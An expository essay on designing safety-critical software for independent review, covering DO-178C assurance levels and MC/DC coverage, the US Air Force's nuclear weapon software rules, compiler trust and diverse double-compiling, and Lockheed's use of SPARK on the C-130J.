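# Design for reviewability in safety-critical software, and how far it extends to trained neural networks

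## What it means for safety-critical software to be reviewable

NASA's *Certification Processes for Safety-Critical and Mission-Critical Aerospace Software* (2003) defines safety-critical software, for flight projects, as software in which a failure or design error could put human life at risk. Such programs move the control surfaces of airliners, shut down reactors and control the arming of nuclear warheads. Programmers write them as source code, which is text in a programming language. Another program, the compiler, translates the source code into object code, the instructions that the machine executes.

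Safety-critical software is reviewable if an independent party can establish, by inspection and analysis, what it does and does not do. Reviewability does not guarantee correctness, and an error-free program may be too tangled for anyone outside the team to show that it is correct. Showing what a program does not do is usually harder than showing what it does. One demonstration shows that the landing gear retracts on command, but to show that it never retracts on the ground, a reviewer has to rule out every path through the program that might lead there. Reviewability also depends on how much effort the review takes. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) gives the rule of thumb that reviewing the case for a system should take at most a tenth of the effort of constructing that case.

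### Hoare's warning

The argument for designing software around its reviewers predates the first aviation software standard, which appeared in 1982. Hoare (1980) attacked Ada, a programming language that the US Department of Defense was then sponsoring, in his Turing Award lecture, *The Emperor's Old Clothes*. He asked his audience not to allow Ada "in its present state" into nuclear power stations, cruise missiles, early warning systems or anti-ballistic missile defences. He had advised the project since 1975 and had watched the language lose simplicity to a mass of features, some of which he thought dangerous. He believed careful pruning could still produce a reliable and safe subset of Ada, but the sponsors had ruled out subsets.

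Hoare came to this view after a software project he managed in the 1960s failed. His employer, the British computer maker Elliott Brothers, abandoned it after more than thirty man-years of work. A senior manager told him it had failed because he had let his programmers do things that he did not understand. From then on he approved nothing he could not follow, and the group began to deliver on time. He concluded that one way to design software is to make it "so simple that there are obviously no deficiencies", and the other is to make it so complicated that there are no obvious ones. Amey (2002), of the British firm Praxis, wrote in a newsgroup reply that Hoare's lecture influenced the decision to create SPARK, a subset of Ada built for proof.

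### Why testing is not enough

For most software, it is reasonable to rely on thorough testing to expose the faults that a complicated language conceals. Testing is not enough for the most critical software because the permitted failure rate is so low. For functions whose failure could bring down an aircraft, the conventional target is less than one failure in a billion hours.

Suppose that a program fails at random at a constant rate λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To claim with 99% confidence that λ is below 10⁻⁹, a tester needs a run so long that a program failing at exactly that rate would survive it only one time in a hundred:

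e^(−λT) = 0.01, so T = ln(100) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 4.6 × 10⁹ hours

That is 4.6 billion hours without a single failure, or about 525,000 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center used a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. A program that just meets it fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, so a test of one copy would take an average of 1,141,550 years to produce the first failure. Testing ten thousand copies at once would shorten this to 114 years, but budgets rarely allow for more than ten copies.

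They also examined the known ways around the problem. One is to repair each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In an experiment whose data they reused, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to under 0.001 after the sixth. A flight program that takes ten inputs a second would need a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. Even if the trend held, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

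Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the versions fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in 10¹² executions. This estimate depends on independence, but programmers working separately tend to make errors on the same hard cases. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence predicts. A team couldn't establish independence by testing its own system either, because if coincident failures occurred once in ten million hours, a century of testing would most likely show none.

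Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive input. A system that receives one input a month, and that testers can exercise in a tenth of a second, needs only 16 days of testing. Flight controls take ten or more inputs a second, so the exception does not apply to them. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that one can scientifically justify only relatively modest claims of reliability.

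None of this shows that inspection does better. By the same arithmetic, no experiment could confirm that formal proof, or any other method, keeps failures to one in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli accept that the choice between methods has to rest on extrapolation or on non-experimental reasoning. But ordinary software is hard for people to reason about. Parnas, in *Software Inspections We Can Trust*, called it "devilishly hard to inspect". Slides from the Software Quality Research Laboratory (2005) list twelve reasons why conventional reviews are ineffective, the first being that reviewers are swamped with information.

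### What no tool can decide

Static analysis, the examination of a program by a tool without running it, could help reviewers, but a theorem limits what it can determine. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does. For example, no tool can determine for every program whether it will ever send a certain command. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, so a tool can always count its lines or find a forbidden word in it.

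No tool can correctly determine, for every program, whether it ever sends the command "release". If one could, we could take any program P, disconnect its outputs, and write a new program that runs P to the end and then sends "release". The new program would send the command exactly when P finishes, so we could use the tool to determine whether P finishes or runs for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every P.

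(Strictly, a real computer has finite memory, so a tool could in principle work through all its states. One kilobyte of memory already has 2⁸¹⁹² of them.)

The theorem applies to tools that must handle every program. Engineers can instead accept only programs from a narrower class, chosen so that a tool can answer the questions they care about. If every loop has a fixed limit on its repetitions and no procedure calls itself, every program finishes, and the construction with P no longer works. This is the reasoning behind a language subset, a programming language with its hard-to-analyse features removed or forbidden.

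Ada's type rules show the idea on a small scale. In an example from AdaCore's *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance*, a programmer declares miles and kilometres as separate numeric types, and the compiler rejects any statement that assigns one to the other. Whether a program ever confuses the two units is a question about its behaviour, but the declarations let the compiler settle much of it from the text alone. Every restriction of this sort has similar drawbacks. Here, the compiler also rejects some programs that would have run harmlessly, and programmers have to write out conversions that they might have left implicit.

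Programmers can also add statements that exist only for the checker. Hoare quoted an early talk in which Turing compared a large program to a long addition. If the column totals and carries are written down, a checker can verify each column separately instead of the whole sum at once. Turing wanted programmers to write definite assertions that can likewise be checked one at a time, and from which the correctness of the whole program easily follows.

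### How DO-178C organises review

Civil aviation has built its practice around the standard DO-178C, which RTCA, an American standards body, approved in December 2011. RTCA's European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same content as ED-12C. *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), guidance from the European regulator EASA, allows a manufacturer to propose another method instead if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety.

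The standard consists of objectives. A separate safety assessment of the aircraft determines how bad a failure of the software could be, and this sets the assurance level and the number of objectives that apply.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Structural coverage required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Statement and decision |
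| C | Major | 62 | Statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | No effect | 0 | None |

Most of the objectives concern a chain of documents that begins with the requirements the aircraft system places on its software. Engineers refine these into high-level requirements, which describe what the complete software does, but not its internal design. A high-level requirement might be that the software warns the crew when airspeed falls below a given margin. Low-level requirements describe each component in enough detail for a programmer to write code directly from them, specifying how often to read the sensor, how many readings to average, and which flag to set. The source code and then the object code follow.

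Traceability is the set of documented links along this chain. Every requirement must lead to code that implements it, and every piece of code must lead back to a requirement. Zietsman (2026) points out in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that code with no requirement behind it counts against the applicant even if it works. The standard uses these links to address unrequested behaviour, since little room remains for it if each piece of code has a stated purpose that a reviewer has confirmed.

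Zrelli, Misson and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance*, worked through much of this process for a drone at level B, using conventional code. They wrote 16 high-level requirements and translated them into a formal model that a tool could search for contradictions. The tool found a case in which the system detected a threat but no avoidance manoeuvre followed, because one requirement was vague about when a manoeuvre should begin and another did not specify which of several threats came first. The team rewrote both, and a reviewer who had not drafted the requirements then went through them with a checklist. All of this happened before anyone wrote the code. Code that faithfully implemented the original wording could have carried the fault into the aircraft.

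Reviewers apply the same method to source code. They compare the code with its low-level requirements and the software architecture, confirm the trace links, and check that the code is accurate, consistent, and follows the project's coding standard. At level B the standard adds seven objectives. According to *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study of the standard's underlying argument, three of these concern verifiability. One of the three makes reviewability a formal requirement on the source code, which must contain no statement or structure that cannot be verified. Level B also requires independence for twelve objectives carried over from level C, so someone other than the author must do the checking.

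### Measuring what the tests have exercised

Under DO-178C, engineers derive tests from the requirements. They then measure structural coverage, the share of the code's structure that those tests exercised. A gap may mean that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the code should not be there.

The three measures differ in strictness, and an example with three conditions shows how. Suppose that software may deploy an engine's thrust reverser only if the aircraft is on the ground and at least one of two wheels is turning:

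deploy if on_ground AND (left_turning OR right_turning)

| Test | On ground | Left wheel turning | Right wheel turning | Deploys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Statement coverage requires the tests to execute every statement at least once, and test 1 alone achieves this because it reaches the deploy instruction. Decision coverage requires the whole expression to be true in one test and false in another, so tests 1 and 2 are enough. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires evidence that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three pairs of tests provide this evidence, because the outcome changes within each pair while only one condition differs: whether the aircraft is on the ground in tests 1 and 2, the left wheel in tests 1 and 3, and the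 right wheel in tests 3 and 4.

Suppose the programmer forgot the right wheel and wrote only "on_ground AND left_turning". Tests 1 and 2 pass, so a team that stopped at decision coverage could miss the mistake, but test 4 exposes it. MC/DC needs only four of the eight possible combinations here, and with ten conditions it needs as few as eleven of 1,024. But MC/DC measures only how thorough the testing is, so even full coverage does not show that the requirement was right, or that the code behaves properly for every numerical value behind each true or false condition.

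### What falls away at level D

The step from level C to level D removes 36 objectives, more than half of the total, including nearly all of those that involve looking inside the program. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements or tests against them, for writing and reviewing source code, for tracing code to requirements, or for any form of structural coverage. The developer must still define a software architecture, but the only required check on it is that any partitions between software components hold. EASA does not count the design description and source code of level D software as part of the type design data, the record that defines the approved product.

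According to Holloway and Graydon, the rules that remain at level D mostly concern the two ends of the chain, the high-level requirements and the object code. High-level requirements must comply with the system requirements, trace to them, and be accurate and consistent. The object code must satisfy the high-level requirements, withstand abnormal inputs and be compatible with the computer it will run on. Any parameter data files, which hold values the program loads separately from its code, must be correct and complete. The rules on configuration management (the control of versions and changes) also remain, as do some on planning and quality assurance. A level D approval is therefore evidence of how the finished program performed against its stated requirements, but much weaker evidence of what else the program might do.

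Even at level A, the standard's effect on safety is uncertain. Holloway and Graydon found that DO-178C and its supporting documents don't usually explain why a given set of objectives should be sufficient. In a separate paper, *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, they grant that aviation software has a good safety record but add that there is little evidence to show whether such standards work, or even what "working" would mean. Butler and Finelli's arithmetic gives reason to expect this lack of evidence.

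### What a neural network is

A neural network is a large arithmetic formula whose constants come from training rather than from a programmer. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes on the sum. A common type of unit, called a ReLU, passes on zero instead if the sum is negative. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights in many small steps until the network's outputs on a set of examples are close to the desired ones. An ordinary program, the inference code, does the arithmetic when someone uses the network. That program can be short and simple, but the weights, which may number from thousands to many billions, determine almost everything the network does.

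## The US Air Force rules for nuclear weapon software

DO-178C specifies the evidence a manufacturer must produce, but it leaves most choices of programming language and style to the manufacturer's own coding standard. The US Air Force leaves far fewer choices open for the software in its nuclear weapon systems. Its manual DAFMAN 91-119, *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), allows only a few programming languages, prohibits a list of constructions that are hard to check, and requires developers to submit the most sensitive code to an outside organisation that searches it for sabotage. The manual is public and only 60 pages long, so it is probably the clearest available example of rules that require software to be reviewable.

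The Air Force last changed the text in August 2022. In June 2025 its Safety Center brought more than 80 specialists together for a three-day rewrite at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico (photographed in Catanach, 2025, *DAFMAN 91-119 re-write*). Segura reported in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* that the rewrite was meant to improve the criteria and give weapon programmes more flexibility, and that the Center expected to publish it later that year. As of December 2026 no new version appears to be public, so the 2022 text, which does not mention machine learning, seems to be the current one.

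A change in national policy also depends on the rewrite. The US military has four standards for nuclear surety, its term for the safety, security and control of these weapons. According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, they had not changed in substance since 1960. The fourth used to require only adequate security. In the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), it covers unauthorised access and actions "by physical or digital means". The new wording takes effect only after the armed services revise their own rules.

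### Critical signals

How closely the Air Force scrutinises a component of a weapon system's software depends mainly on what the component can do to a critical signal. A critical signal is an action or message that helps to ready a nuclear weapon for use or makes it safe again. The Department of the Air Force lists seven kinds. Five correspond to steps in using the weapon: entering the code that authorises its use, giving the reversible consent that begins a nuclear mission (prearming), arming, launching a missile and releasing a bomb. The sixth validates the target location before the fuze can operate. The seventh is the safing command, which puts the weapon into a state where a launch or release would not cause a nuclear detonation.

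The office in charge of the weapon has to trace each signal from the human act that starts it to the function it activates. The trace lists every component along the way, what that component could do to the signal, and what protects the signal from it.

This analysis reduces the amount of code that reviewers have to examine closely. For example, a component that converts an encrypted prearm message from one digital format to another might garble the message but could not turn it into a different valid command, so the Air Force does not treat the component as affecting safety. The aim is to shrink the trusted computing base, the part of a system that must be correct for the safety claim to hold. A program that shares memory with critical code becomes part of this base because it could accidentally overwrite that code's data, so it has to undergo the same review. Developers can avoid this by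 putting the programs on separate processors or by using an operating system that confines each program to its own memory.

The Air Force counts it as a safety failure if the system fails to cancel a command that the operator has withdrawn, but generally not if it fails to pass on a launch command, which is a reliability failure. Reviewers therefore have to show that no critical signal occurs without authorisation and that the safing command is always delivered. Designers can make this easier to show by adding a small device that deactivates the critical functions when a "keep alive" message stops.

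The Air Force sets no numerical limit on how often the software may get this wrong. For the weapon itself, the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) limits the probability of a premature detonation in normal conditions to one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. But that limit applies only before the weapon receives its enabling inputs, which include the unique signals that operate its safety devices. It doesn't cover an aircraft computer sending those signals by mistake, so the argument that this won't happen rests on the review of the software.

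### Two independent verifications

An organisation independent of the developer carries out the review, which takes one of two forms. The Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation (NSATE) checks that the software meets its safety requirements. The Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA) checks this and also that the software does nothing else that could violate nuclear safety.

| | NSATE | NSCCA |
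|---|---|---|
| Typical software | Navigation, targeting data, test equipment | Code that starts, alters or validates a critical signal, or that shares memory with such code |
| Presumed cause of defects | Accident | Accident or sabotage |
| Test procedures | Reviewers may reuse the developer's | Reviewers write their own, aimed at sabotage and unintended actions |
| Security of the review | Normal industry practice | Special measures against sabotage of the review, and change records that nobody can forge |

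In both forms, the reviewers must not belong to the same company as the developer. If both are government bodies, they must not share a manager below the head of a major command or agency. A former reviewer must wait at least three years before joining the developer's team on the same programme. The reviewers must also obtain their own compilers and test tools, from the original suppliers wherever possible.

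In both forms, the Department of the Air Force forbids the reviewers to share their methods or plans with the developer, and even their defect reports should not reveal which procedure found the defect. Someone who knew the tests could write code that passes them but misbehaves elsewhere. NSATE reviewers may adopt and improve the developer's test procedures, but they can't hand the improved versions back, so even an honest developer goes on working with weaker tests.

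Ordinary verification, including NSATE, assumes that nobody introduced a defect on purpose, but NSCCA reviewers must look for deliberate defects. They send any that resemble sabotage directly to the Safety Center. *MIL-STD-1822A(USAF)*, a related U.S. Air Force standard on nuclear certification, states that the purpose of NSCCA is to ensure that a program "cannot perform in any way that could contribute to a nuclear safety violation". This requirement covers everything the program might do, so passing a list of tests can't establish that the program meets it, especially if an adversary chose the conditions under which the program misbehaves.

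Each form of review should end with a comparison of object code. The reviewers compile the source code they examined and compare the result, bit for bit, with the software the developer delivered. If the two are identical, the delivered program came from the reviewed source code. Without this step, a developer could submit clean source code for review and deliver different software.

This depth of review slows changes. Many software companies release updates several times a day after automatic tests, but the Air Force does not allow this for nuclear critical software because it would bypass the independent reviewers. The Safety Center certifies a release as a whole, and moving the software to a different processor or compiling it with changed tools requires a new review. If the developer modifies software that is subject to NSCCA, the reviewers must also analyse every component that exchanges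 data with it.

Almost every requirement in the manual comes with the instruction that verification should "prove" compliance, but reviewers can do this by testing, demonstration, inspection or analysis. The Air Force never requires a formal, machine-checked mathematical proof. It also considers running the software more likely than inspection to expose anomalous behaviour, particularly in complex systems, so reviewability supplements testing in this scheme.

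### What the coding rules let a reviewer conclude

The most general rule is that reviewers should be able to understand and easily audit all the source code, including code that a tool generated. Engineers often design control software as diagrams and have a tool write the program. A reviewer who studied only the diagrams would have to trust the tool. The Department of the Air Force therefore wants reviewers to evaluate the source code itself, with models and documents as supporting material. This rule uses "should", whereas most of the specific rules below use "shall", which makes them binding unless the Air Force grants a deviation.

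**Single-purpose components.** The lowest-level components that start or pass on a critical signal may do nothing else, and they must check the state of the system before they act. A reviewer who wants to know when the release signal can go out can find the component that sends it, read the conditions it checks, and list the places in the program that call it. If the same component also updated a display and logged temperatures, the reviewer would have to work through many more calls, most of them irrelevant.

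The rules forbid storing the pattern of the prearm signal in a directly usable form in source code or configuration files. The software may assemble the pattern only after an operator has acted. By Rice's theorem, no general tool can determine how software will behave, but a tool can easily search a file for a pattern, so under this rule part of the check can be done by searching text.

**Distinct data patterns.** If a program stores "armed" and "not armed" as 1 and 0, a single faulty bit turns one into the other. The Air Force requires longer patterns for critical signals and system states, chosen so that an error in two bits never produces another valid pattern. Any two valid patterns must therefore differ in at least three bits. For example, 10110010 and 01100110 differ in four, so one or two errors in either leave a pattern that matches neither, and the software can reject it. A reviewer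 can check the whole list by counting the bits that differ between each pair of patterns.

The rules prohibit unused code, because code that never runs in normal operation might run after a fault or might hide sabotage. The preferred check is statement coverage, which reveals any statement that no test has run. Developers must document code they can't test, such as the handling of some rare errors. The Air Force calls statement coverage a conclusive way to show that no unused code remains. It is adequate for that purpose, but it is weak evidence that the code is correct, and the manual does not require the stricter MC/DC.

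The Air Force forbids global variables, which any part of a program can read or change. If a program of 400 procedures kept the weapon's state in a global variable, a reviewer who wanted to know what could change that state would have to check all 400. Without global variables, the reviewer only has to check the procedures that receive the state. The Air Force also forbids reading a variable before the program gives it a value. Such a variable contains whatever was previously in that memory, so the program's behaviour would depend on something that does not appear in its text.

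The manual requires a limit on the depth of recursion, which lets a reviewer check that enough memory is available. A recursive procedure calls itself, and each unfinished call occupies some memory. If each call needs 200 bytes and the calls can go at most 50 deep, they need at most 10,000 bytes. The manual sets no equivalent limit on loops. Instead, developers have to show that code which cancels a critical signal or issues a safing command meets its deadlines in the worst case. Each nuclear critical processor also has a hardware watchdog timer, which detects software failures and triggers a controlled shutdown.

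The rules forbid a program from allocating memory after start-up. Programs often request more memory as they run, and a request may fail hours into a mission because none is left. If the program makes all its requests at start-up, a shortage appears before the mission begins. Reviewers can then add up the memory the program will use without considering every order in which it might request and release memory.

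Several rules ensure that the program the reviewers examined is the one that runs. Software may not modify its own instructions, and the processor's memory protection must mark instructions as read-only and data as non-executable. The rules forbid just-in-time compilation, in which a program translates parts of itself into object code while running, because the result can vary between runs. The final bit-for-bit comparison would then cover only part of what the processor executes. The software must also use a static memory map that keeps each item at the same place in memory on every run, so that faults that depend on position are easier to reproduce. This rule weakens security, since ordinary operating systems shuffle these positions to make attacks harder.

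New software should be written in Ada, C or C++ and follow a recognised coding standard, such as MISRA C or Ada's Ravenscar profile. An automated tool should check that it complies. Developers need permission to use assembly language, which is close to the processor's own instructions. Mature languages have published definitions, so reviewers can look up what a statement means. The Ravenscar profile removes many of Ada's features for running tasks in parallel, which is the kind of pruning Hoare recommended.

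The Department of the Air Force counts scripts, parameters, configuration files and data files as software if they affect what the weapon system does. Otherwise a developer could move behaviour from the program into a table that nobody would review. A file of neural-network weights would also be software under this definition. This may soon matter in practice. In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warned that AI was already entering nuclear systems without the frameworks needed to manage the consequences. The Department of Energy's order, issued a month earlier, requires protection against the subversion of software, firmware and chips, but its requirements do not mention AI.

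### Trusting the compiler

The Air Force asks that compilers be mature and come from a reputable source, but it does not certify them. It requires developers to buy compilers in a way that prevents the insertion of malicious code, such as a blind purchase, in which the seller does not know that the customer is building a nuclear weapon system.

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained the danger in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He had come across the idea in an Air Force critique of the security of Multics, an earlier system. Suppose an attacker alters a compiler so that, whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password that always works. Anyone who reads the compiler's source code can find this alteration, so the attacker adds a second one, which inserts both alterations into the new compiler whenever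 the compiler compiles its own source code. After building and installing this version, the attacker deletes both alterations from the source code. Every compiler built from the clean source code with the installed version will still contain both alterations.

No inspection of source code would expose such a compiler, and the bit-for-bit comparison might not either. Reviewers obtain their copy of the compiler independently, so they would notice tampering that affected only the developer's copy. But the Department of the Air Force wants both organisations to use the same tools. If the supplier's original contains the alteration, both organisations will produce the same corrupted program, and the comparison will find no difference.

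The blind purchase gives some protection against Thompson's attack, which requires the compiler to recognise the program it is meant to corrupt. A supplier who has never heard of the weapon system would struggle to build a compiler that recognises its source code. But the secrecy is hard to verify, and it doesn't protect against accidental errors in the compiler.

David A. Wheeler developed a direct test, diverse double-compiling, which he set out most fully in his doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009). In the simplest case, the supplier claims to have built a compiler A by having A compile its own source code, s. The tester needs an unrelated compiler, T, that can also compile s. Writing T(s) for the program that T produces from s, the tester carries out two steps:

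A₁ = T(s)

A₂ = A₁(s)

A₁ will not match A bit for bit, because T chooses different machine instructions. But if T translates s correctly, A₁ behaves as s prescribes. It should then translate s exactly as an honest A would, so A₂ should be identical to an honest A. If A contains Thompson's alterations, A₂ will lack them, and comparing the two will show the difference. To escape detection, the attacker would also have to corrupt T in a way that yields the same final result.

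Wheeler formally proved the method and applied it to four compilers, including GCC, a large compiler widely used in industry, and a small, deliberately corrupted compiler, whose corruption the test detected. The method requires compilation to give the same output each time. A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source code, so someone still has to read that code, which for GCC runs to millions of lines. The Air Force does not require this test, or even access to the compiler's source code, which a commercial supplier might refuse to an anonymous customer.

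The manual is stricter about custom chips, whose designs engineers also write as source code. Reviewers must verify that the finished chip is logically equivalent to that code. The manual has no comparable requirement for compiled programs, although a compiled program can also differ from the source code that people read.

### Operating systems and human readers

Developers may normally use commercial or open-source software only if they have the source code and have fully reviewed it. The Department of the Air Force makes an exception for real-time operating systems, which schedule a computer's tasks so that they meet their deadlines. Developers can use such a system without reviewing its source code if it has been on the market for at least five years and its manufacturer still supports it, fixes defects and adds functions at least once a year, and has changed the core of the scheduler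 less than twice a year on average.

A record of use is weaker evidence than it may appear. Supporting a claim of less than one failure in a billion hours requires 4.6 billion failure-free hours. Five years is about 43,800 hours, so about 105,000 copies would have to run continuously for the whole period. A popular operating system may well run on that many machines, but nobody records every failure. The copies are also not all the same program, because new functions are required every year. Five good years with other customers are also little evidence about sabotage intended for this customer.

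The exception matters because the operating system often keeps critical code separate from everything else. Reviewers can ignore much of a weapon system's software on the grounds that it can't reach the critical part's memory. A flaw in how the operating system separates programs would invalidate that argument, and the flaw would be in code the reviewers did not have to read.

Careful reviewers can miss malicious code even when they have the source and can trust the compiler. The Underhanded C Contest invited programmers to write short, innocent-looking C programs that secretly misbehaved. The 2015 task was to write a program that helps inspectors decide whether an object is a real warhead, and the entries showed that even short source code can mislead reviewers. NSCCA is meant to catch this sort of deception, and the coding rules leave fewer places to hide it. How often the reviewers would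 succeed is unknown. The Air Force could find out by planting harmless faults in a copy of the code and counting how many the reviewers detect, but the manual does not require such a trial.

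## The C-130J and the Chinook: aircraft software that could and could not be checked

Unlike the US Air Force, the British Ministry of Defence has asked for proof that safety-critical code meets a formal specification. Its interim Defence Standard 00-55 of 1991 called for both the specification and the proof, as well as static analysis of such things as memory use and timing. *The Value of Verification*, by King, Hammond and colleagues, reports that some suppliers thought this unrealistic with the technology available then.

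During the 1990s Britain's Ministry of Defence bought C-130J transport aircraft from Lockheed and Chinook helicopters from Boeing. Analysts could check most of the C-130J's main software because Lockheed changed the way it wrote the code. They gave up on the Chinook Mk2's engine software after reviewing 17% of it. Eight Chinook Mk3s then spent years in storage because nobody could show that their cockpit software met British standards.

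### How Lockheed came to use SPARK

The C-130J is a version of the Hercules transport, which Lockheed had been building since 1955. Lockheed developed new electronics for it at its own expense, and the software had to satisfy both civil and military authorities. Martin Croxford of Praxis and James Sutton of Lockheed described the project in a paper reprinted in *SPARK*, a brochure from Praxis Critical Systems, which sold the SPARK language. The main software, about 200,000 lines, ran on two mission computers and two backup units. It carried data between the radar, the engine controls, the fuel system and the cockpit displays. This required a great many functions, but they were independent of one another and easy to describe exactly.

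Lockheed was partway through the design when the ministry chose the aircraft and asked for extensive static analysis. Lockheed approached several British firms, including Program Validation Limited, which had developed SPARK and later became part of Praxis. SPARK is a subset of Ada with comments, called annotations, that state what each part of a program should do. A tool called the Examiner checks the code against the annotations.

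Ordinary Ada compilers ignore the annotations, so Lockheed could use a commercial compiler. *Correctness By Construction* (Amey, 2002) gives this as a reason for restricting an existing language. A language designed from scratch for proof may be more elegant, but companies can't buy a compiler for it or hire people who know it.

### What SPARK removes

Many language subsets just leave out features that have caused trouble. The designers of SPARK, a subset of Ada, wanted the source code alone to determine what the compiled program does. Standard Ada does not guarantee this, because it leaves some choices to the compiler.

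One of these choices is the order in which a program evaluates the parts of an expression. Suppose the variable Count holds 5, function F sets Count to 0 and returns 1, and function G returns Count. Then F + G is 1 if the program evaluates F first and 6 if it evaluates G first. A reviewer can't tell the order from the program text, and the next version of the compiler may change it. SPARK forbids functions from having side effects, which are changes to anything outside the function, so every order gives the same answer.

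Aliasing, in which two names refer to the same piece of memory, causes similar trouble. A procedure might record a transfer of fuel by adding the first tank's contents to the second and then setting the first to zero. If a caller names the same tank twice by mistake, and the tank holds 100 kg, the Examiner rejects the call, because the record may end up showing 0 kg or 200 kg, depending on whether the compiler gives the procedure the original record or copies of it.

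In the 1990s SPARK also excluded pointers, exceptions, parallel tasks, goto statements, recursion and, like the Air Force rules, memory allocation at run time. Later versions allow some of these features again, including pointers since 2019, under rules that still prevent harmful aliasing.

### What the contracts add

The annotations form a contract for each procedure. In the notation of the time, "global" lists the outside variables that the procedure uses, and "derives" states which inputs each output depends on. "Pre" gives the precondition, which must hold when the procedure starts, and "post" gives the postcondition, which the procedure guarantees when it ends. When a procedure calls others, the Examiner needs only their contracts, so it can analyse one part of a program before anyone has written the rest.

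The Examiner can check "global" and "derives" without any proof. It traces the paths through the program's text and looks for faults such as variables that might be read before they have a value. In Amey's simplified example, a function decides whether to ring a bell in the cockpit. The bell should ring for warnings and cautions but not for advisories. The programmer forgot to handle cautions, so for those the function returned whatever happened to be in memory. Most random bytes are not zero, and the compiler treated any value other than zero as "true", so the bell usually rang for cautions, as it should, and a test that took the faulty path could still pass.

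A week of testing at Lockheed had failed to find the real error behind this example. After converting the code to SPARK, engineers found it in 20 minutes. Chapman's *Industrial Experience with SPARK* reports about 30 person-days of fruitless testing and about one person-hour of analysis for what seems to be the same incident.

### From a contract to a proof

With preconditions and postconditions, programmers can also state what the answer should be. This procedure finds the midpoint between two altimeter readings in feet:

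```
procedure Midpoint (Low, High : in Integer; Mid : out Integer)
--# derives Mid from Low, High;
--# pre  0 <= Low and Low <= High;
--# post Low <= Mid and Mid <= High;
is
begin
   Mid := (Low + High) / 2;
end Midpoint;
```

The caller must supply two readings in ascending order, neither of them negative. In return, the procedure guarantees a result that lies between them.

The Examiner works backwards from the postcondition. The only statement sets Mid to (Low + High) / 2, so the postcondition will hold afterwards if it already holds with that expression in place of Mid. The precondition has to guarantee this, which gives the following verification condition:

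If 0 ≤ Low and Low ≤ High, then Low ≤ (Low + High) / 2 and (Low + High) / 2 ≤ High.

This is now a purely arithmetical statement, and it is true. The sum lies between twice Low and twice High, so half of it lies between Low and High. Rounding down keeps the result in that range because both readings are whole numbers. The proof covers every permitted pair of readings, whereas a test covers only one.

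Computer arithmetic has limits, however. If the processor stores integers in 16 bits, the largest is 32,767, and any larger sum overflows. The Examiner can generate a condition for this as well:

If 0 ≤ Low ≤ High ≤ 32,767, then Low + High ≤ 32,767.

This condition is false, because readings of 20,000 and 20,010 feet add up to 40,010. With Ada's run-time checks switched on, the program would raise an exception. With the checks off, the sum would typically wrap round to −25,526, and the procedure would report an altitude of −12,763 feet. Testers could easily miss the overflow, because it never happens while both readings are at or below 16,383 feet. A prover can't prove a false condition, so this one stays on the list for an engineer to examine.

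Writing Mid := Low + (High − Low) / 2 fixes the problem. No intermediate value can now exceed High, and the prover can establish both conditions. An unproved condition doesn't always mean there is an error, since the prover may be too weak or the contract may leave out something it needs. Loops take more work because the programmer has to state a condition that remains true on every pass and separately show that the loop ends.

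For the C-130J, Lockheed took its postconditions from tables of requirements. Each row of a table gives a range for every input and a formula for the output, so engineers can check that the rows cover every combination of inputs. Croxford and Sutton print an example with four rows. The procedure that implements it has four branches, and the Examiner generated 11 verification conditions for that procedure.

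### What the C-130J figures are worth

According to Chapman, Lockheed wrote the core of the mission computer software, about 80% of the total, in SPARK. Before the final civil tests, Lockheed used only the Examiner's flow analysis on this code. The proofs were done later, in Britain, so they contributed little to the savings Lockheed reported.

Lockheed said it saved 80% of the budget it had set aside for MC/DC testing, the strictest form of structural coverage. Much of the usual expense comes from repeating tests after each repair, but this code reportedly entered testing with less than a tenth of the faults normal for safety-critical software. Lockheed also claimed four times the productivity of comparable earlier programmes.

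All of these figures come from Lockheed through Praxis, which sold the tool. Lockheed measured itself against industry norms and its own expectations, and no second team wrote the same software in ordinary Ada for comparison. Chapman, who worked for Praxis, gives part of the credit to Lockheed's mature processes, its formal requirements and the test cases it generated from those requirements.

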